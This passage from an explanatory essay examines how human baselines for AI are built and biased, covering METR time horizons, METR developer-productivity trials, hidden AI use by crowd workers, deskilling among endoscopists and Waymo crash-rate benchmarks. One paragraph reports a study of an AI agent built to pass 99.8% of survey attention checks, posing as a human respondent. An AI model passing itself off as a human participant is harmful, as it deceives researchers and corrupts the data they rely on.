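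The official uncertainty is also large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the human times for so many of the long tasks are guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

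METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Nobody could have completed a task that long under the original eight-hour limit, so human times for such tasks have to come from estimates or from a different way of collecting baselines.

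### Does METR understate time horizons?

METR agrees that counting only successes pushes its horizons down. In a January 2026 note, METR says that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours would increase the measured task lengths. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would add about 25%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) has since reanalysed METR's data. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, so a published horizon of five hours would become about 6.4 to 7.4 hours.

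The January note replies that baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons. This is a fair objection to counting every failure as evidence of a longer task, but it doesn't justify ignoring all of them, since some people presumably failed because the task was hard. The right correction is probably above zero and, if many of the failures were due to a lack of expertise, smaller than the one ErnestScribbler found.

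Other errors work in the opposite direction. METR thinks its human times are probably too long for experts doing their usual work, because the baseliners had much less background knowledge. The January note adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners. For the newest models, noise in the longest human times probably inflates the horizons.

These errors may roughly cancel for a model like Opus 4.6. Raising its horizon by 28–47% to account for the failed attempts and then lowering it by 25–40% to account for noise would put it between 23% below and 10% above the published figure. This is a rough guide, since the two corrections come from separate analyses and might overlap.

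Whether METR understates horizons also depends on which people the models are compared with. Compared with contractors new to the code, the published horizons are probably too low for models whose results depend mostly on tasks with measured times, but compared with maintainers, they could be several times too high. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so choosing the wrong people could distort them more than dropping the failed attempts.

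### Effects on the level and on the trend

An error that changes all human times by the same proportion changes the horizons' length but not how fast they grow. If every task takes 50% longer than METR estimates, every true horizon is 50% longer than the published one, but the doubling time is still correct.

This is why METR has more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this by forecasting when models will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon starts at o1's 39 minutes and doubles every 218 days, reaching one month would take about 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would delay the date by only 0.6 years, but making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

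The trend changes only if the error varies with the length of the task. Suppose the true human time is related to the recorded time by

true time = c × (recorded time)^γ

Taking logarithms shows that each true horizon is then c × h^γ, so the true doubling time is the measured one divided by γ. If recorded times are correct for one-minute tasks but eight-hour tasks really take 50% longer than recorded, γ is about 1.07. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 would then fall from 131 days to about 123.

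The effect is small because the tasks cover a wide range of lengths. METR makes this argument in its January note, and ErnestScribbler's results support it. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, including the one that counted failed attempts.

The HCAST contributor checked the trend differently, by removing all the tasks with estimated times, and the forecast date for month-long tasks barely moved. But the contributor suggested this might have been because the models of the time rarely completed the estimated tasks anyway, and warned that the errors could matter for later models. Models now complete much longer tasks, so the check is less reassuring.

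The trend could plausibly be wrong in either direction. Kwa and colleagues point out that failures are most common on long tasks, so dropping them lowers the recorded times for those tasks the most and makes progress look too slow. The contributor describes a bias that would make progress look too fast, because easier tasks tend to have measured times, which are probably too short, while harder tasks tend to have estimated times, which may be too long.

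Errors in measured horizons distort short recent trends the most. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, or 1.3 doublings. If the second figure should have been 8 hours, which is within the range of METR's noise correction, the horizon doubled only 0.7 times and growth was about half as fast. The same error would hardly affect a trend that began with GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds.

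Other benchmarks show similar trends, which would be reassuring if their errors were independent. A critic of METR's chart, writing in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that the errors aren't independent, because many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times. If people consistently guess too high for long tasks, all the benchmarks could overstate the growth rate.

Even with perfect human times, a doubling of the time horizon wouldn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with its human time. Among tasks that took humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although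 both are tenfold increases. Fixed overhead might partly explain this. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on 5-to-15-minute tasks, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

ErnestScribbler identifies another possible bias. METR tried to match baseliners to suitable tasks, so it may have given the hardest ones to its strongest people. They would finish long tasks faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have, making those tasks look shorter, and horizons would actually be growing faster than the chart shows. The available data can't test this, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR which baseliners attempted which tasks.

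## Can a baseline of people working without AI still be collected?

An unaided human baseline requires people who work without AI for the length of a study. Ten years ago almost everyone already worked without it. Many professionals now rely on AI every day, so researchers have to ask them to stop using it during the study. Some refuse, some agree and then use it secretly, and those who follow the rules may be out of practice at working without it.

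Two METR trials of how AI affects software developers' speed show how selection effects distort a study. In both, the human baseline is the time developers take to complete tasks when they can't use AI.

### What randomisation protects

In a randomised trial, people or tasks are assigned to a treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups should be alike in other respects. But randomisation can't remove volunteer bias, the selection bias that arises when people decide for themselves whether to take part, because it only applies to those who enter the trial. The comparison is still fair for the volunteers, but it may be wrong for everyone else.

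Informative dropout occurs when people or tasks leave a study for reasons related to the results they would have had. This can make the comparison wrong even for the people who volunteered. Suppose a drug has unpleasant side effects, and patients stop taking it when they don't feel any better. The patients still on the drug at the end will look healthier than the untreated group even if the drug doesn't help them.

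### The first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks of up to two hours and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

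Across the 246 completed tasks, work took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The participants had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The forecasts also helped to correct for luck in which tasks went to which group. Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

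where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1. Without this adjustment the slowdown would have been 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

Dropout doesn't seem to explain the result. Developers failed to finish seven tasks in the no-AI group and six in the AI group, and the slowdown among developers who finished all their tasks was 21%. Volunteer bias was harder to rule out. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that heavy users of AI might not want to give it up for half of their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one developer said after the trial that they probably wouldn't join the next one for this reason.

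### The second trial

By the next trial, many more developers felt the same way. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, and the data cover more than 800 tasks. METR paid $50 an hour this time.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
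|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect or a small slowdown. The +19% and −18% figures are also not fully comparable, because the first includes six developers who are missing from the second. A fairer comparison would use the same ten people in both trials.

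According to METR (2026), a growing share of developers said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even if they were paid and could choose the tasks. One developer said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Those who did join could still keep tasks out of the trial. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Because developers submitted tasks before the coin flip, this removed the tasks where AI helps most from both groups and didn't make the groups unequal.

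A single task of that kind can make a large difference. Suppose AI has no effect on nine of a developer's ten tasks and cuts the tenth from 20 hours to 2. METR's equation works with logarithms, so the average effect is the geometric mean of the ten time ratios:

(1⁹ × 0.1)^(1/10) = 0.79

AI therefore reduces the typical time by 21%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured effect is zero, no matter how many other tasks the trial includes.

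Finally, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them.

### Why METR calls the estimate a likely lower bound

Refusals and withheld tasks both make AI look less useful, provided that developers have some idea of where it helps them. The first trial gives reason for doubt, since its developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found that the forecasts in the second trial did contain some information. On tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, it reduced the time by 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. (TFD tried several cut-offs and picked one that gave a large difference, so the true gap may be smaller.)

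The pay cut probably added to the bias. A developer who wanted at least $100 an hour to work without AI would have joined the first trial but not the second. Some of the increase in refusals may therefore be due to lower pay rather than better AI.

The unfinished tasks probably bias the result in the same direction. If developers give up on the longest no-AI tasks, the ones they finish make unaided work look quick. Adjusting for the forecasts corrects for tasks that the developer expected to be long, but not for tasks that turned out harder than expected.

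Two other problems could distort the results in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, such as by writing more or fewer tests.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup, although it thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. That conclusion is reasonable given the biases, but it doesn't account for chance. The intervals extend to a 9% slowdown, so the measured speedups could still be too high by chance.

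The size of the possible underestimate depends on tasks that nobody observed. TFD calculates a 6% speedup for the whole sample, then assumes that half the data are missing and resemble the most favourable results in the other half, which gives a speedup of about 20%. The overall time reduction would also be 20% if only a quarter of tasks were missing and AI halved the time they took. If AI instead cut the missing tasks from 20 hours to 2, the reduction would be 46%.

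### Redesigning the trials

Some of the other designs METR has proposed keep the no-AI group. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay participants more. This should reduce refusals but may be expensive. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries. It also notes that trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. If a task takes three times as long without AI and participants are paid by the hour, each result in the no-AI group costs three times as much.

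Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but heavy AI users would have more reason to refuse to take part, since they could lose AI completely. The trial would also need more people to detect the same effect.

Researchers could instead give everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold tasks from the study. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which presumably made recruitment easier. But because the pilot only compared two AI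 models, it doesn't show how either group would have compared with unaided people.

Other methods don't require an experiment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and compared changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet. Coding productivity rose, but slower code review limited the gain in finished software. Firms choose when to adopt, so early adopters may have been improving faster anyway, and fewer firms remain that haven't adopted AI.

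Researchers can also estimate how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. METR (2026) analyzed coding sessions and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its staff, which it called a soft upper bound. Epoch AI, a research institute, used AI judges to make similar estimates for contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. It estimated that 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI also treats its estimates as an upper bound, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

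Questionnaires are the cheapest method, but they reintroduce volunteer bias. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. The staff may have been more realistic because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI in the first trial.

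### People who use AI when they shouldn't

Researchers can't be sure that a person who agrees to work without AI will do so. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance. One pointed out that patients in the untreated group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone with internet access can open a chatbot.

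Crowd workers have been using AI since the early days of ChatGPT. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise text. They trained a classifier on summaries known to come from people and from AI, applied it to the workers' summaries, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used AI. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found that about 30% used it when they had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste reduced that share by about half.

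Suppose people score 60% on a test by themselves and 90% with AI. If a third of them secretly use AI, the "human" baseline is

(2/3 × 60%) + (1/3 × 90%) = 70%

A model that scores 65% would then appear worse than humans when it is really better. In a trial that compares people with and without AI, hidden use makes AI's benefit look smaller. If the hidden users gain as much as everyone else, the measured benefit is the true benefit multiplied by the share of the no-AI group who follow the rules.

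AI agents can now complete an online study without human involvement. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. The experiment showed that such agents could get into online panels, but it did not measure how many are already there. Because these agents pass almost all attention checks and some people fail them, the checks can raise the proportion of agents in a sample. If agents are 10% of the participants who start a study, and the checks remove 29% of the real people and none of the agents, agents will make up about 14% of those who remain.

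### Safeguards and their side effects

METR's first trial suggests that supervision is an effective way to stop people from using AI. Developers in the trial usually recorded their screens, and METR found AI use in only 3 of the 54 no-AI recordings it examined. At least one of those cases looked accidental. AI use at this rate would lower the measured effect of AI by only about a twentieth.

Recording probably discourages some people from taking part. An open-source developer's code is already public, so a recording reveals little new, but a bank's programmers would usually need their employer's permission. Studies that require recording are therefore likely to recruit open-source developers and freelancers. People who dislike being watched may also decline or work differently.

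Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested blocking websites or lending people restricted laptops to keep them from using AI. These measures are more reliable than asking people not to use it, but they can slow people down by also taking away their usual tools. The baseline would then be too low for people who normally work on their own computers.

Another suggestion was to monitor the no-AI group and remove anyone who breaks the rules, or to offer an amnesty after the study so that people can admit to using AI. Both let researchers exclude contaminated results, but exclusion can also bias the baseline. The people most tempted to cheat may be those who find the task hardest. If so, keeping their results raises the baseline because they had help, but removing them also raises it because the weakest performers are gone. It is better to prevent cheating, and several of the researchers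 recommended rewarding people for following the rules. Rewarding good performance, however, can give the no-AI group a reason to cheat.

### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

If people lose skill by relying on AI, an accurate unaided baseline will fall over time, and AI will look more useful even if it hasn't improved. One of the researchers on METR's first trial raised this possibility in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The researcher wrote that developers with a lot of AI experience might show a larger speedup simply because they had become worse at programming without it.

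The trial couldn't settle the matter. At first, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. Then a second developer reported having had over 100 hours all along, and including that person's tasks reduced the speedup to roughly zero.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel. They compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and after the AI was introduced.

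| Period | AI used? | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Doctors may have come to depend on the AI, but there are other explanations. The patients differed between the two periods, and the second group may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Only 19 doctors took part, all at centres that had joined a trial of AI, and three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

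Whether AI seems to have helped depends on the baseline. Doctors using AI did about 3 points better than doctors working unaided in the same period, but about 3 points worse than unaided doctors before AI arrived. By the study-base rule, a hospital that has never used AI should compare doctors using AI with unaided doctors who have never used it. A hospital deciding whether to switch its AI off should use a baseline of doctors who are used to AI but are working without it, since its own doctors would be in that position.

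### Old baselines or new ones?

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by reusing baselines from before chatbots were common. The crowdworkers who took the GLUE language tests in 2019 couldn't consult ChatGPT and hadn't lost any skill by using it. But an old baseline also keeps the faults of the original study, such as low pay or unsuitable recruits, which can't be fixed now. It also can't cover new tasks, including the week-long software jobs that the latest models can do.

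Baselines can also go out of date as people's ordinary tools change. Paskov and colleagues warn that comparisons with outdated baselines may no longer reflect realistic conditions. Researchers also have to decide what counts as "without AI". METR's first trial banned AI autocomplete in the no-AI group but allowed search engines, some of which use AI themselves. If a study banned search engines too, its participants would be working in a way that would be unfamiliar to most people.

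For skills that change slowly, such as reading comprehension, an old baseline from well-chosen people is probably better than a new one from an unsupervised online panel. The case for new data is stronger for software development, where both the tools and the work have changed. Researchers can still collect it if the tasks are short, the supervision is good and the pay is high enough to attract people who would rather use AI. Baselines for tasks that take days are much harder to collect, because few heavy AI users will give it up for that long and those who agree are unlikely to be typical.

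A firm deciding whether to hand a job over to an AI agent may not need an unaided baseline. Its staff probably use AI already, so it should compare the agent with those people working with their usual tools. They should also be easier to recruit, since they wouldn't have to give up AI. Unaided results matter more if the firm wants to know how much it gains from AI in total, or how its staff would cope during an AI outage.

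## What happens when the human record holds only reported cases?

Some human baselines come from existing records, such as police files on road crashes, so nobody has to volunteer or give up AI for a study. Police files cover all kinds of drivers over billions of miles, but they contain only reported crashes.

Ascertainment bias is the error that results when events come to light more often in one group than in another. Driverless cars are a clear example. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required their operators to report crashes under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025 the order covered contacts that caused any property damage. A car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance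 Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that car insurers fund. Human drivers generally have to call the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000, and many don't call even then.

### A worked example

Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles and report half of them. An AI driver has 6 over the same distance, and its operator reports them all. The recorded rates are then 4 for the humans and 6 for the AI, so the AI appears to crash 50% more often when it crashes 25% less often.

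If d is the share of crashes that reach the record, then

recorded AI rate / recorded human rate = (true AI rate / true human rate) × (d for AI / d for humans)

In the example, the true ratio is 6/8 and the reporting ratio is 1/0.5, which multiply to 1.5.

Researchers can fix the comparison by estimating all the human crashes or by counting only the AI crashes that people would have reported. If people would have reported half of the AI's crashes too, the second method gives 3 against 4, which is again 25% better. The two methods can disagree if the crashes differ in severity. If the AI's crashes were so minor that people would have reported only a third of them, the second method would give 2 against 4, which is 50% better.

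### How Waymo came out four times worse than humans

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American robotaxi service. The engineer Missy Cummings calculated that its cars crashed about four times as often as human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) found that this result came from comparing every contact Waymo reported with only the human crashes reported to police. They work for Waymo, but their data are public and the arithmetic is easy to check. The three comparisons below set Waymo's first 1.76 million driverless miles in San Francisco against human driving, measured in vehicles involved in crashes per million miles.

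| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Waymo | Humans | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury | Police-reported, national | 16.5 | 4.1 | 4 times as high |
| Any damage or injury | Local, with an estimate of unreported crashes | 16.5 | 10.5 | 57% higher |
| Police-reported | Police-reported, local | 1.7 | 5.86 | 71% lower |

The first row is a mismatch, the difference in the middle row could be due to chance, and the last row is based on only three Waymo crashes.

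Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, point out a second mistake in several early studies, including Cummings's, which counted crashes instead of crashed cars when calculating the human rate. If a town has six cars that each drive 2,000 miles in a year, and two of them collide while a third hits a fixed object, there are two crashes but three crashed cars. The average driver therefore crashes once every 4,000 miles. Dividing the town's 12,000 miles by two crashes gives 6,000, which makes the drivers look safer than they are. A robotaxi company's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human rate should count cars too. Nationally, there are 1.78 vehicles per police-reported crash.

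### Would a person have called the police?

In *Rise of the machines*, published in July 2026, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made the most detailed independent attempt to apply the human reporting rule to driverless cars. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then removed those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred while a human was driving, leaving 736 with usable descriptions.

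The three researchers read the company's account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. A complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally didn't. A tow alone wasn't enough to decide, because a light knock to a sensor can disable a driverless car. At least two researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577, so "yes" and "maybe" together made up 22% of the total.

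Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

The result depends heavily on the judgements about reporting, as the study's own counts show.

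| Waymo driverless crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Waymo would have matched the human rate with about 203 reportable crashes. For the true count to be that high, the researchers would have to have been wrong about 139 of the 308 incidents they judged not reportable, or 45%. That seems unlikely, although smaller errors could easily change the size of Waymo's lead.

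One objection to the comparison is that the human figure counts crashes that police recorded, while the Waymo figure counts crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. If real people report fewer crashes than that, the study counted too many Waymo crashes. The researchers also knew that every case involved a driverless car, and they had no human crashes already known to be reported or unreported on which to test their judgement.

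They did check their answers against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. The rising percentages suggest that the coding was sensible. Teoh and colleagues also infer that their count of reportable crashes is, if anything, too high. But those percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their crashes involved police, and the rate is 59% lower than the human one instead of 68%. (People may be quicker to call the police about a car with no driver, in which case 83 is too many.)

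A further weakness is that the companies wrote the descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a written version of the police-report test to the federal data. The model classed 26.8% of the incidents in a comparable sample as reportable or possibly reportable, while the IIHS researchers found 21.6%. Increasing Waymo's count in proportion would make its rate about 61% lower than the human rate. Jang also found that the descriptions often leave out important facts. Of 512 incidents in which a separate field named a police agency, the model classed 237 as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police.

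Waymo's lead also varied by city. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. Some evidence supports this. Some Californian police agencies send the state few or none of their reports on crashes without injuries. According to Scanlon and colleagues, such crashes made up 33% of the San Francisco records they studied but 72% of those from the Phoenix area. When Teoh and colleagues compared only injury crashes, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

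### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo also publishes its own, more current comparison on an online dashboard, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company chooses the methods, but it bases them on peer-reviewed papers by its staff and releases the underlying data.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
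| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The human figures start with police records and mileage estimates for the places where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there:

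benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area i) × (human crash rate in area i)

Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does 75% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5. If it has 4 crashes per million miles, its rate is 43% above the city average but 20% below the rate for people driving the same mix of places. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. This could matter for a taxi service because human crash rates are generally higher late at night.

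For injuries, Waymo also adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% below that.

The adjustment matters far more for minor crashes. NHTSA estimates from a telephone survey and insurance records that people don't report 60% of damage-only crashes. Researchers who fitted cars with cameras and sensors put the figure at 84%. Correcting for underreporting means multiplying the recorded number by 2.5 under the first estimate and by 6.25 under the second. With these two corrections, Scanlon and colleagues got national rates of 9.4 and 21 crashed vehicles per million miles for all damage and injury crashes combined. A robotaxi with a rate of 15 would be much worse than humans by the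 first benchmark but much better by the second.

This is why Waymo emphasises severe outcomes, which are more likely to be reported. A deployed airbag, for example, usually means a hard impact and is expensive to replace. Waymo does not adjust airbag or serious-injury crashes for underreporting, because people report severe crashes more reliably and it has no estimate of underreporting for airbag crashes. If people still fail to report some of these crashes, Waymo's true lead is larger than the table shows.

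The serious-injury figure may be biased in the other direction. Waymo confirms these cases from police reports, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The dashboard's figures imply about 3 confirmed cases, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Even 10 missed cases would leave Waymo 78% below the benchmark.

Tows can make driverless cars' crashes look more severe than they were, because operators often collect a car that can't continue by itself, even after slight damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow and 159 in which only the other vehicle did. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared about ten times as common among driverless cars' crashes as among human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

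Injury counts have a different problem, since a crash involving an empty robotaxi puts fewer people at risk. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty. Among the crashes that Jang compared, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those with human drivers. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

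### Fatal crashes

Deaths are the hardest outcome to leave unreported, but they are rare. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, though they were not directly responsible for either. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death, so Waymo appeared to be worse than human drivers.

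The human figure counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues give the vehicle rate for 2021 as 1.96 per 100 million miles, or one per 51 million, which would make Waymo's rate slightly lower. Neither result means much, because with only two events, a 95% confidence interval for Waymo runs from roughly one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Raifman and Waymo agree that the company hasn't driven far enough to settle the question.

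Zipper also quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the cars' safety. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses this, but it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and its data end in 2024.

### Which drivers belong in the benchmark?

All these comparisons use an average across drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. This is the right baseline for estimating how robotaxis change the number of crashes if the robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers. They may mostly replace taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but Waymo says no public data cover those drivers' crashes and mileage in enough detail.

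A stricter benchmark is a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. Waymo calls this standard NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict") and uses it to test how well its software avoids collisions. It has no matching crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. If impaired and distracted driving accounts for a share m of miles and a share c of crashes, the rate for everyone else is

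attentive rate = average rate × (1 − c) / (1 − m)

Suppose impaired and distracted drivers account for 10% of miles and 40% of crashes. Excluding them would lower the IIHS human rate from 4.06 to about 2.7 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 53% lower than the human rate instead of 68% lower. If they drove the same 10% of miles, they would have to cause about 72% of all crashes to eliminate Waymo's lead over the remaining drivers. Waymo therefore probably crashes less often than attentive drivers too, though this conclusion is weaker than the one about average drivers.

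Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wants to compare robotaxis with a "careful and competent" driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) illustrates this standard with a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica. A child ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school at morning drop-off, and a Waymo car braked but hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo's defenders argued that a human would have hit the child at a higher speed. By Koopman's standard, the main issue is whether the car should already have slowed down, given the double-parked vehicles, the crossing guard and the children nearby.

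Changing Lanes is not persuaded, in the Santa Monica case, by the objection that people can always say after a crash that a careful driver would have been more cautious, because the warning signs there were visible in advance. It suggests specific rules for places such as school zones. It takes the concern about delay more seriously, because each mile that a safer-than-average robotaxi doesn't drive may go to a drunk or tired human. But a robotaxi that met the higher standard would replace those drivers too.

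Koopman's standard is useful for judging how a car behaved in a particular situation, and a low average crash rate doesn't excuse driving too fast past a school. But the standard can't replace the average driver as the baseline in a crash-rate comparison, because police records don't show which miles careful people drove.

### Estimating the cases nobody reported

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many events are missing from the records. Biologists use it to count animals by marking and releasing some, then checking how many in a second catch have marks. For road injuries, the two catches can be a police list and a hospital list.

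Suppose police record n₁ injured people, hospitals record n₂, and m people are on both lists. If the lists are independent, police should have recorded the same share of the hospital's patients as of all N injured people:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

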